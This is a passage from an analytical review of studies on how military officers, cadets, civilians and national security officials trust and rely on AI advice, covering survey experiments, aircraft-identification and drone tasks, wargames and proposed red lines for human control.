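For strategic AI under machine oversight, trust fell by 18.8 per cent and support by 18.3 per cent, each relative to its own baseline. These similar percentages do not show that trust and support were equal. If baseline support was higher than baseline trust, support was still higher after both had fallen.

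### The cadet studies

In November 2023, Lushenko also gave a version of the nine-feature survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. He reports in his Modern War Institute article that nearly 500 cadets completed it and produced more than 4,000 ratings, roughly nine each.

The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. In the simple model of trust, the cadets seem to have a higher baseline and put less weight on precision. That weight also seems to depend on how useful the system is, which the model leaves out.

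Lushenko says that misplaced optimism does not explain the cadets' trust. The design gives him some support, because all respondents read how precise each system was. A cadet who trusted a system of "moderate" precision wasn't ignoring its errors out of faith in technology, since the cadet had just read about them in the profile. But a cadet might take "moderate" to mean 90 per cent and a colonel 60 per cent, in which case the cadet would be more optimistic. Stating precision as a number for both groups would settle this.

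The second study, Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (*Armed Forces & Society*, 2024), uses a typology of AI-enabled warfare that, like the war college experiment, separates tactical AI under machine oversight from AI for strategic decisions. In 2026, Lushenko cited it for the distinction between battlefield and war-room AI, and for the findings that military personnel don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely and want AI to comply with domestic and international law.

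In the Army War College podcast, Lushenko reported that cadets "can be trained to trust and support" tactical AI under machine oversight about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. This implies that the cadets trusted the strategic AI more before that training.

If so, the level of decision matters to cadets as well, but possibly in the opposite direction. The senior officers ranked strategic AI under machine oversight last. However, Lushenko did not say in the podcast whether a human or a machine oversaw the strategic AI that the cadets trusted. If a human did, the cadets may simply have preferred human oversight, and the two ranks may agree.

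The two cadet studies may share respondents. Their questions differ, since one study varies nine features and the other is about types of warfare. But Lushenko ran both of his war college experiments in the same month at the same places, and he may well have done the same with the cadets. Until he clarifies this, it is safer not to count the studies as two independent samples, because if the same 500 people answered both, anything unusual about them would affect both sets of results.

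### Why the cadets are more trusting

Cadets and war college students differ in experience and education as well as rank. Many of the senior officers at the war college had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones, but few cadets can have done either. Education may also matter, because officers with more education trusted AI less in the war college experiment, and most cadets have yet to finish a first degree.

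Cadets' youth and early exposure to digital technology may not explain their attitudes to AI. Lushenko cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007, the generation of most cadets in 2023, were sceptical of AI. He also said in the podcast that cadets could be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives.

Sparrow had a different worry. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders, who panicked needlessly, or they may have stopped noticing harms that their elders were right to fear. The cadets' greater tolerance of inaccurate systems is consistent with either explanation. They might realistically accept that every sensor and every soldier makes mistakes, or they might not yet appreciate what misidentifying a target involves.

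If experience makes officers cautious, the cadets of 2023 will probably become more like today's colonels as they are promoted, but if their attitude belongs to their generation, they could bring it with them to senior staffs in the 2040s. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish between these possibilities. Someone would have to survey the same cadets again as captains and majors, and even then, changes in AI since the first survey could explain a change in their answers.

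### Why rank is not level

Junior officers mostly fight battles and senior ones advise on wars, but as far as Lushenko's account shows, the cadets and the senior officers rated the same kind of technology. The result is therefore about rank rather than the level of decision.

A study that changed both the level of decision and the rank of the respondent at once would be no better. Suppose researchers ask cadets about a targeting tool and colonels about a strategic adviser, and find average trust of 0.70 among the cadets and 0.50 among the colonels. The two invented armies below would both produce that result.

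| | Army A: tactical tool | Army A: strategic tool | Army B: tactical tool | Army B: strategic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Colonels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If a study asks cadets only about tactical AI and colonels only about strategic AI, it can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of level. Lower trust among the colonels could mean that colonels trust AI less than cadets do at every level, or that respondents of every rank trust strategic AI less than tactical AI. Each respondent's trust would be the same across levels in the first case but not in the second.

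For some purposes, the reason for the difference wouldn't matter. A company that sells targeting tools to lieutenants and planning software to generals mainly needs to know how much each group will trust the product it uses. The reason matters when an army wants to move lessons or people from one level to the other. Army A could study how its colonels treat targeting tools and expect them to trust strategic tools to a similar degree, but Army B would be wrong to expect this.

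Sparrow similarly warned in the podcast that senior commanders shouldn't extrapolate from their own attitudes to those of younger people. Lushenko also treats the questions separately in his 2026 article, calling for more research on rank and generation as well as on the level of decision and the type of oversight. Other research on cadets doesn't answer these questions. Samotin (2026), for instance, reports an experiment that compared 236 West Point cadets with the public, not with senior officers.

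To separate rank from level, researchers need ratings from both ranks at both levels in a real army. Lushenko may already have most of them. He asked senior officers about tactical and strategic AI in the war college experiment, and seems to have asked cadets about both in the study with Sparrow. If the scenarios and rating scales match, he could combine the two datasets and check whether moving from a tactical to a strategic decision changes trust by the same amount for cadets as for colonels.

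## Evidence from tactical tasks

The officers and cadets in Lushenko's surveys rated technology they had only read about. Many tactical tasks allow a stricter test because they take seconds and have a right answer. A researcher can show someone an aircraft, tell them how a machine identified it, and see whether they change their mind.

### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn built an experiment around this idea. Participants learn to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practise five times without a time limit and find out after each attempt whether they were right. They then complete ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features is completely hidden.

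After each answer, a "team member" offers an opinion, and the participant can keep the first answer or change it. Three things about the advice vary at random: whether it comes from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser has had "extensive testing and training" or is "still undergoing testing", and whether the advice is right. These combine into eight conditions. In a ninth, the team can't be reached and the first answer stands.

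Participants don't know that the advice is right or wrong at random, or that the extensively tested adviser is therefore no more accurate than the one still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They focused mainly on people's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

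They describe the middle of this curve as automation bias, but a changed answer isn't always a mistake. People who did badly in practice provide better evidence. In that group, only about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, although few respondents were at the top of the AI background scale, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1.

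Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after advice from the algorithm. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. What people were told about the algorithm's testing had a small effect, raising the rate by 1.7 percentage points. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI in general, so a good test record may do little to persuade those who don't.

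Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. They had a chance to test this assumption three years later.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, out of 529 they had contacted through a required course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

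| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Background in AI (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| General trust in AI (0–1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
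| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds, because participants could check the advice against the picture in those rounds. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public on either measure. The higher pair of percentages is more informative because it excludes rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice.

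The two groups' average trust in AI was almost the same, so a questionnaire alone would have missed this difference. An individual's trust score also didn't predict whether that person would follow wrong advice. The questionnaire asked about AI in general, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting", which may be why it didn't predict how people would treat one algorithm. Despite the similar averages, cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets disagreed.

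Cadets paid attention to the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, but whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference. The young civilians hardly responded to either. (These rates are on a different footing from the 14 and 23 per cent in the table, which are about twice as high. The paper doesn't explain why, but cadets change their answers much less than civilians in both sets.)

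Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Real tools that have passed long tests usually deserve more trust, so the habit is sensible, but the label in this experiment had no connection with accuracy. If a supplier exaggerated how well it had tested a targeting tool, people who relied on such labels would be easier to mislead than people who ignored them.

#### Did training make the difference?

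West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped but say they can't prove it.

The study's analysis provides little support for AI education as the explanation. People with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice when the analysis controlled for group. The gap between cadets and civilians also remained after accounting for practice scores, age, sex and trust in AI. Something else about the cadets may matter, such as their wider military training or how seriously they took the task. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became common.

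Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less convincing for university-educated people under 26, many of whom started using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. A fairer test of training would be to teach a random half of a cadet class about automation bias before giving the whole class the task.

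#### Did cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets were about as prone to algorithm aversion as the public, at 44 and 45 per cent respectively. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

This measure seems flawed. The cadets' percentage is a share of 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice ($236 \times 5 \times 4/9 \approx 524$), so it must include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm already agreed. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after seeing the algorithm give the same one would count as averse to algorithms.

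A rough calculation suggests that cadets refused about half of the corrections they needed, and civilians about four in five. The algorithm was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of these and changed it in 29. If cadets were right at first as often as in practice, about 59 of their first answers in those 258 rounds were wrong. The same calculation for civilians gives about 382 wrong first answers and 78 changes.

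These estimates are uncertain, especially for the cadets, because they rest on small numbers and assume that people were as accurate under time pressure as in practice. Still, cadets may well have been better than civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues could settle this by counting only the rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a wrong answer.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Someone who keeps their answer may distrust the algorithm or may feel sure of the answer. The task also can't detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a soldier who relies on software to flag vehicles in a drone feed could repeatedly miss vehicles it fails to flag, without ever accepting or rejecting advice. Cadets may also behave differently from sergeants or experienced officers, whom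 the researchers suggest testing next.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Civilians followed bad advice far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which used a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images one after another, each for about two thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

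In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people changed their answer 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 participants, they changed their answer 67 per cent of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65 to 41 per cent. They reversed their decisions on whether to kill at similar rates.

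The robot's appearance had little influence. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and a talking machine with no human features was about as persuasive as a humanoid. People who thought the robot was intelligent or felt unsure of their own answer were more likely to defer to it.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is right in the sense that the advice was worthless. But participants had little way to find that out. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have concluded that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. But the disagreement could just as easily have convinced participants that they were bad at a difficult memory test. In the second experiment, participants rated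 the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

The contrast with the aircraft task suggests that people are less likely to follow wrong advice when they can check it. In the easier aircraft rounds, young civilians followed wrong advice only 18 per cent of the time. Some of them had already chosen the wrong answer and had nothing to change, but even if that was true of half, the rate among the rest would be about 36 per cent. They could compare the aircraft's features with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol. The experiments differed in many other ways, including the talking robot, so this comparison isn't proof. Horowitz and Kahn's results provide some support from within a single experiment, since participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

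Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their minds after first judging a target to be civilian than after first judging it to be an enemy, so the robot could more easily persuade them not to kill than to kill. This fits the strong effect of civilian deaths on trust among Lushenko's senior officers, though people playing a simulation had no real enemy to fear. Holbrook and colleagues also say they designed the task to make the decision feel serious and uncertain, not to resemble real military targeting.

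People can also use a tool about as much as they should and still gain little from it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible targets in an undersea threat detection experiment. Participants used it in a reasonably calibrated way, but when they were alert they did no better with it than without it. They reported less trust in the tool as they grew tired or spent longer with it, but fatigue did not change how they used it.

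### Controllers who preferred a pilot overhead

Soldiers who call in air strikes have much more at stake than people in an online experiment. For *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) surveyed about 450 American controllers, who direct these strikes, and observers, who help them, between 2014 and early 2015. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone. In interviews, controllers chose one crewed A-10 attack aircraft over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

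Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. The soldiers' answers to the A-10 question are the clearest sign that they wanted something besides capability, because the question compares one aircraft with ten of the same type. They seem to have wanted a pilot who shared the danger.

Critics offered two simpler explanations. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, attribute the preference to unfamiliarity. Howard, a former controller, had directed both kinds of aircraft in Iraq. They compare the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would rather have one horse or ten horseless carriages. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) instead blames the narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield that a drone's camera gives its pilot, a problem that better drones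 could fix.

Macdonald and Schneider looked for an effect of experience and found nothing conclusive. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat had much the same preferences as those who had not. Controllers with above-average contact with drone pilots were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but the difference could have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). Since drones accounted for only a fifth of the average respondent's missions, the survey may have included too few people with long experience with drones to detect an effect.

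A group of officers, including several drone pilots, made a stronger objection, that soldiers' behaviour didn't match the survey. Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, report that in the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly forces at serious risk. Some hit within 25 metres of them. Controllers often had fighter aircraft available too, and used both.

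This is good evidence that controllers relied on drones when lives depended on it, but it doesn't show that they had stopped preferring a pilot overhead. Anderson and colleagues explain that the Reaper's small missile can hit an enemy in an alley where a fighter's bomb would also kill the troops it was meant to protect. A controller might choose the Reaper for its missile and still wish that someone were in the cockpit. The fighting in Sirte also came after the survey. By then crews had more experience, and attitudes may have changed.

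Anderson and colleagues also criticise the sample, because observers aren't qualified to control air strikes themselves and because Macdonald and Schneider asked respondents to suggest others, which can produce a sample of like-minded friends. Both are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, though a fair amount of bias probably wouldn't account for a preference of almost 90 per cent.

The survey's relevance to AI is more doubtful, because a controller who calls for a Reaper talks by radio to a human pilot, who decides how to carry out the attack. Anderson and colleagues describe this as teamwork between people. The controllers' answers show that troops in danger may care where a pilot sits, but they don't show how the same troops would treat an algorithm.

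### What a soldier needs to ask about a weapon

Mezzacappa and colleagues tried to capture this kind of concern by asking soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy". Besides covering fire, they asked about staying concealed, guarding a flank, avoiding killing friendly troops and carrying out an order to kill without detailed supervision. General trust scales omit all of these topics.

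The questionnaire did not measure trust well, but the answers revealed three groups of related questions. One was about whether the robot works and follows the mission plan, another about whether it is negligent or dangerous, and a third about how it compares with a soldier. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that soldiers may trust a robot to follow a plan and still fear being near it when it fires.

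Mezzacappa and colleagues also had soldiers fill in questionnaires before training, after training and after using the equipment, which could show how trust changes with experience. In one live-fire event, soldiers dropped practice munitions from three drones until all three broke. In another, an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers completed a round of practice. The researchers have not reported how these failures affected trust, and were still analysing their data in 2025. Those results would be especially useful because the soldiers watched the machines fail, while participants in most other studies only read a description.

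### Which factors have support

The table brings in Lushenko's nine-feature survey, since most of its scenarios look tactical, and keeps what people say apart from what they do.

| Factor | Stated trust or preference | Observed reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Precision or testing | Senior officers trusted the most precise systems more | Cadets followed tested advisers more; civilians did so only slightly |
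| Human control | Senior officers preferred shared control to full autonomy | Not tested, because participants always had the final say |
| Risk to civilians | Senior officers distrusted systems that killed many civilians | Civilians were harder to talk into killing than out of it |
| Risk to friendly troops | Controllers preferred crewed aircraft | Controllers still used drones very close to friendly troops |
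| Difficulty of the task | Not tested | Civilians changed their answers more often when the task was harder |
| Confidence or skill in the task | Not tested | Civilians with more of either followed advice less |
| Background in AI | Not tested experimentally | Among civilians, reliance rose with some background and fell with more |

The evidence is strongest for precision or testing, because officers responded to it in their ratings and cadets in their decisions. Even here, "extensive testing" is only roughly equivalent to "maximum precision", since a tool can be tested extensively and perform badly in the tests.

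Lushenko's nine features do not include task difficulty or the user's skill, but these could make the same tool's advice more influential in one job than in another, especially where users can't check that advice.

Most of the evidence on these two factors comes from civilians. In the experiments with known right answers, the participants most like soldiers were Kahn and colleagues' cadets, who were still students. The controllers and the soldiers with armed robots had far more relevant experience, but nobody has reported how often they followed a machine that was wrong.

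## Evidence from campaign staffs and strategic advisers

Researchers could score the cadets' answers because every aircraft was either friendly or hostile. Campaign staffs and strategic advisers seldom get questions with such clear answers, so most research on them records what they say about AI or follows them through one exercise. This research is better evidence of what they want from a tool than of whether they would be right to trust it.

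### Finnish officers and an AI-generated picture of the war

A campaign headquarters works from a common operational picture, a shared display of where forces are and what is happening to them. If software builds the display, its errors can spread into every plan the staff makes, even if people make all the decisions. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) asked 134 Finnish officers whether they could "directly rely" on a picture produced by an AI system in operations that combine several kinds of forces.

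The officers took Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. They came from all branches of the armed forces and from the Border Guard, and typically had ten to fifteen years of service. Of those invited, 69 per cent took part. About two thirds of the participants also explained their answers in writing.

Many respondents wrote that they could rely on an AI-generated picture only if the system had been thoroughly tested and had proved reliable in practice, and if they could understand how it worked. Some thought such a picture would often be better than a human one, because software can combine more data and makes fewer mistakes than a single person. They still wanted a person to help interpret it. Others would not rely on it yet but expected to later.

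Testing and reliability also mattered in the tactical studies, but those studies did not cover understandable logic. Understandable logic may matter more to a campaign staff, which can't easily check for itself what the software shows. Suppose the software shows an enemy brigade moving south. A satellite may have photographed the brigade's tanks an hour ago, or the software may have inferred the move from a change in radio traffic. A planner who can't tell which will struggle to decide how much to rely on the report.

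Turunen and Keinonen also asked whether advanced AI could independently manage "precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers objected to letting AI make decisions that affect human lives and wanted a person to remain responsible for lethal force. One suggestion was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Another was that AI could issue an order as well as a human when there was practically no alternative.

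Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers strongly support AI for demanding tasks as long as a human stays "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises the system and can step in. In many of the comments, officers ask for more than supervision. Those who want a human to have the last word are asking for a person to approve each decision, which a supervisor could not do properly if the AI issued sixty orders an hour. Turunen and Keinonen also point out, correctly, that a commander who chooses to use an AI-operated weapon has still made a human decision, but by that standard almost every system is under human control.

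The study asked whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring, and the answers changed markedly over its course. Several officers said such a limit would deliberately weaken one's own performance, while those in favour cited the current state of the technology and people's capacity for original thought. By autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would only give an adversary the advantage.

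This change was in support, and trust may not have changed with it. The officers who answered in 2025 were probably different people from those who answered in 2023, so the shift doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Rivalry seems to have mattered more to the Finnish officers than to the Americans in Lushenko's nine-feature survey. The Americans' trust did not clearly depend on which other country used the technology. The two results are consistent if rivalry makes officers want a system without making them trust it.

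Turunen and Keinonen told the officers to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This kept legal objections out of the answers, but the survey therefore can't show whether regulation affects trust. The questions also did not specify a level of war. Campaign headquarters and brigades both depend on common operational pictures, and a limited operation with orders to soldiers sounds mostly tactical.

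### Staffs that plan with a machine

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame in which staff officers had AI help with a plan. Students on a course for theatre army staffs played the game, which was about the Pacific, at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the GPT-4o language model on a classified network. After seeing the results of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start.

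Once the organisers allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. The resulting plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the officers noticed the flaw, but one still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. They blame automation bias and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to the first proposal one hears.

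Anchoring can occur without much trust. A team can anchor on a colonel's first idea as easily as on a machine's, and officers who no longer trusted Donovan at all might still have produced a patched version of its plan. The timing of advice may therefore matter as much as its source. In the aircraft task, participants always gave their own answer before they heard the adviser's. Researchers could test the effect of timing on staffs by giving half the teams a flawed plan at the start and giving it to the other half after they had drafted their own.

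Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and a single half-hour episode from one team can't show how often staffs make this mistake. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle resources much better. The episode is compatible with the 36 per cent time saving that Scale AI advertises for its planning agents, because faster planning can still produce a bad plan.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training proposed a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they evidently did not anchor on it. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan, which Wilcox and Metcalf take as a sign that generative AI can't reason abductively, or infer something plausible in a situation without precedent. Hunter and Bowen, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a similar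 argument against AI in command at both the tactical and strategic levels. But the exercise is weak evidence that AI lacks this ability, because the students missed Taiwan too and their omission doesn't show that they can't reason abductively.

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is based on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading AI adoption about battlefield command in the UK. The researchers identified difficulties including technological limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies. They also expect AI to change how command posts work and how the military sees itself. Interviews like these are good for finding concerns that a survey might leave out, but they don't measure how much each concern lowers trust.

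Balis and O'Neill argue that promising to keep humans in control, the usual response to such concerns, is no longer adequate because AI is advancing quickly and will be used in so many command tasks. If they are right, the Finnish officers' preferred safeguard will become harder to apply as AI spreads, since one officer can't closely supervise dozens of tools at once.

### Crisis intelligence from an algorithm

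At least one experiment has produced a clear result on strategic decisions. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) reports two survey experiments that presented American national security experts with crises between states. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had.

The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers almost alike when identifying aircraft. Whether an analyst is human may matter more to someone deciding whether to use force against another state. But timing may also explain part of the difference. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg published their results in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, while the cadets did their task in 2025. Experts who now use AI every week might react less strongly.

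Reluctance to act on AI's analysis does not always reflect distrust. An expert may think the analysis is as accurate as a human's but dread explaining to Congress that the United States bombed a port because of an algorithm. Distrust does not always favour peace, either. A sceptical adviser will be slower to recommend a strike if AI reports that an enemy is about to attack, but may also be slower to stand down if it reports that the enemy's troops are only on exercise.

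In the other experiment, experts considered a scenario in which a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. They thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only people operated it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg infer that practitioners forgive AI's errors less readily than people's. The experiment does not measure trust in one's own AI, but it suggests a risk that a targeting cell may never consider. If other governments react as these experts did, an American AI error could provoke a harsher response than the same error by a human crew.

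*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame that allows a more direct study of accuracy. Players acted as US National Security Council officials in a crisis with China and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training, setting each to high or low. This design can show whether accuracy matters to people making a strategic decision, but because the machine is a weapon, the players' choices would reveal little about how far they would trust an AI adviser.

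### Senior British officials and an AI warning

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and officials. They then ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials received intelligence assessments based on made-up output from a plausible classifier (software that sorts items into categories).

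The officials scrutinised this AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they usually do other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that did not depend on AI. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would open an investigation because of an AI finding, but would not take high-stakes action on that finding alone.

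Some of this caution is what the mathematics of evidence would recommend. Suppose that hostile states run 10 out of every 100 suspicious networks of social media accounts, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of the state-run networks and 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 9 of the 10 state-run networks and 9 of the remaining 90, so a flagged network has only a 50 per cent chance of being state-run. Now add an independent human source who judges such networks correctly 80 per cent of the time. If this source also says that a flagged network is state-run, the chance rises to 80 per cent:

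$$\frac{9 \times 0.8}{9 \times 0.8 + 9 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The second source has to be genuinely independent. If the human reached the same conclusion by reading the classifier's report, their agreement adds nothing.

The exercise can't show whether the officials were too cautious, because it had no second group that received the same assessments from an equally reliable human source. If such a group had acted more readily, that would have been a sign of algorithm aversion. Hughes and colleagues warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

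The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. Those with expertise led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant lacked the confidence to decide at all because they knew too little about AI. Participants wanted an expert in the room and authoritative statements about a model's strengths and limits.

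#### Trusting the analyst

Officials usually see a finished assessment, not the software's output, and caveats can be lost between the two. In 2004 Britain's Butler Review found that several key judgements before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. British analysts now use standard terms to express how likely something is and how confident they are.

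Hughes and colleagues suggest how AI could fit into this system. An analyst would simplify technical information, such as a model's error rates and the origin of its training data, into one measure of the model's accuracy and one of its consistency over time. The analyst would then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help determine the wording of the assessment. The analyst would remain responsible for the judgement.

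A single rating saves officials time but can hide a difference that matters in a crisis. One model might be right 80 per cent of the time in every kind of case, while another is right 95 per cent of the time in familiar cases and 50 per cent in new ones. If two thirds of past cases were familiar, both would have an average accuracy of 80 per cent, but the second would be right only half the time in an unprecedented crisis. An official who sees only the final rating has to trust that the analyst noticed this difference.

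Participants generally agreed that most finished assessments would need to say little about AI except that analysts had used it. In some cases its role might be too small to mention. Yet Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment suggests that mentioning AI can change what people do. If two governments received identical analysis, the one whose analysts disclosed their use of AI might be less willing to act. Hughes and colleagues recommend formal guidance on when to disclose AI use, and short optional briefings for decision-makers before they rely heavily on AI-enriched intelligence.

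### Decisions that practitioners would keep for people

A recent American survey suggests that familiarity with AI is not enough to make officials ask for less assurance, although Hughes and colleagues had thought they might as AI became part of daily life. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most used AI tools at least several times a week, and 87 per cent had worked for the US government. Some respondents still considered current systems too unreliable to use without careful human checking.

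Their trust also depended on the type of AI. Forty-two people answered questions on nuclear weapons, and their comments distinguished sharply between models whose reasoning a person can trace and generative models such as chatbots. Traceable models might earn their trust, but several said generative models could not. One worry was that nobody would have time to confirm an AI-generated warning before a nuclear decision. If an army used a traceable model to find vehicles and a generative one to advise on strategy, its officers might trust the generative model less because of the technology, even if the level of war made no difference.

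Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked which "red lines" the practitioners would propose for AI:

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI may not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI may not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |

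The same people answered every item, so this is a rare comparison of support for human control across different kinds of decision. A majority wanted human control in each case, but the majority was far larger for nuclear use than for lethal force in general. This gap counts against the claim that human control matters equally at every level. It also fits Lushenko's war college experiment, in which machine oversight had more support for tactical decisions than for strategic ones.

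Still, people can favour a ban for reasons other than distrust. The question was about preventing escalation or large-scale harm, which draws attention to nuclear weapons. The sample may also overrepresent people who worry about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. That could inflate all four percentages, though it is less likely to explain the gap between them.

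More than half of the practitioners also identified AI-generated fake intelligence as a leading threat. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give an example from July 2026, when Google briefly released a tool that let anyone create false satellite images in Google Earth. Within a day, fabricated images appeared of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. An adviser using an accurate image-recognition model could have reported these fires as real. Provenance, meaning where information came from and who handled it, can therefore limit how much anyone should rely on an accurate tool.

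### Arguments about AI and the decision to go to war

Much of the writing on AI and the choice to start a war consists of argument. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces the journal issue that contains Lushenko's article, and the Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) offers policy recommendations from a 2022–2025 project. Such work can suggest factors for researchers to test, but it doesn't show how much those factors affect trust.

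One possible factor is how well an AI system is integrated into a government's existing routines. Müller and colleagues focus on the engineers, lawyers and project managers who do this work. As a warning, they cite the American officials who accidentally included a journalist when they discussed an imminent operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. This happened because one official's phone had stored the wrong number, not because the app's encryption failed. A strategic adviser could have a similar problem with an excellent model that nobody had connected to the latest intelligence.

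Müller and colleagues also argue that leaders often don't know in advance what they want from such a tool, beyond the right advice. This makes trust harder to define. A minister who expects only "good advice" has no clear standard for judging the tool, and may trust whoever presents its output most persuasively.

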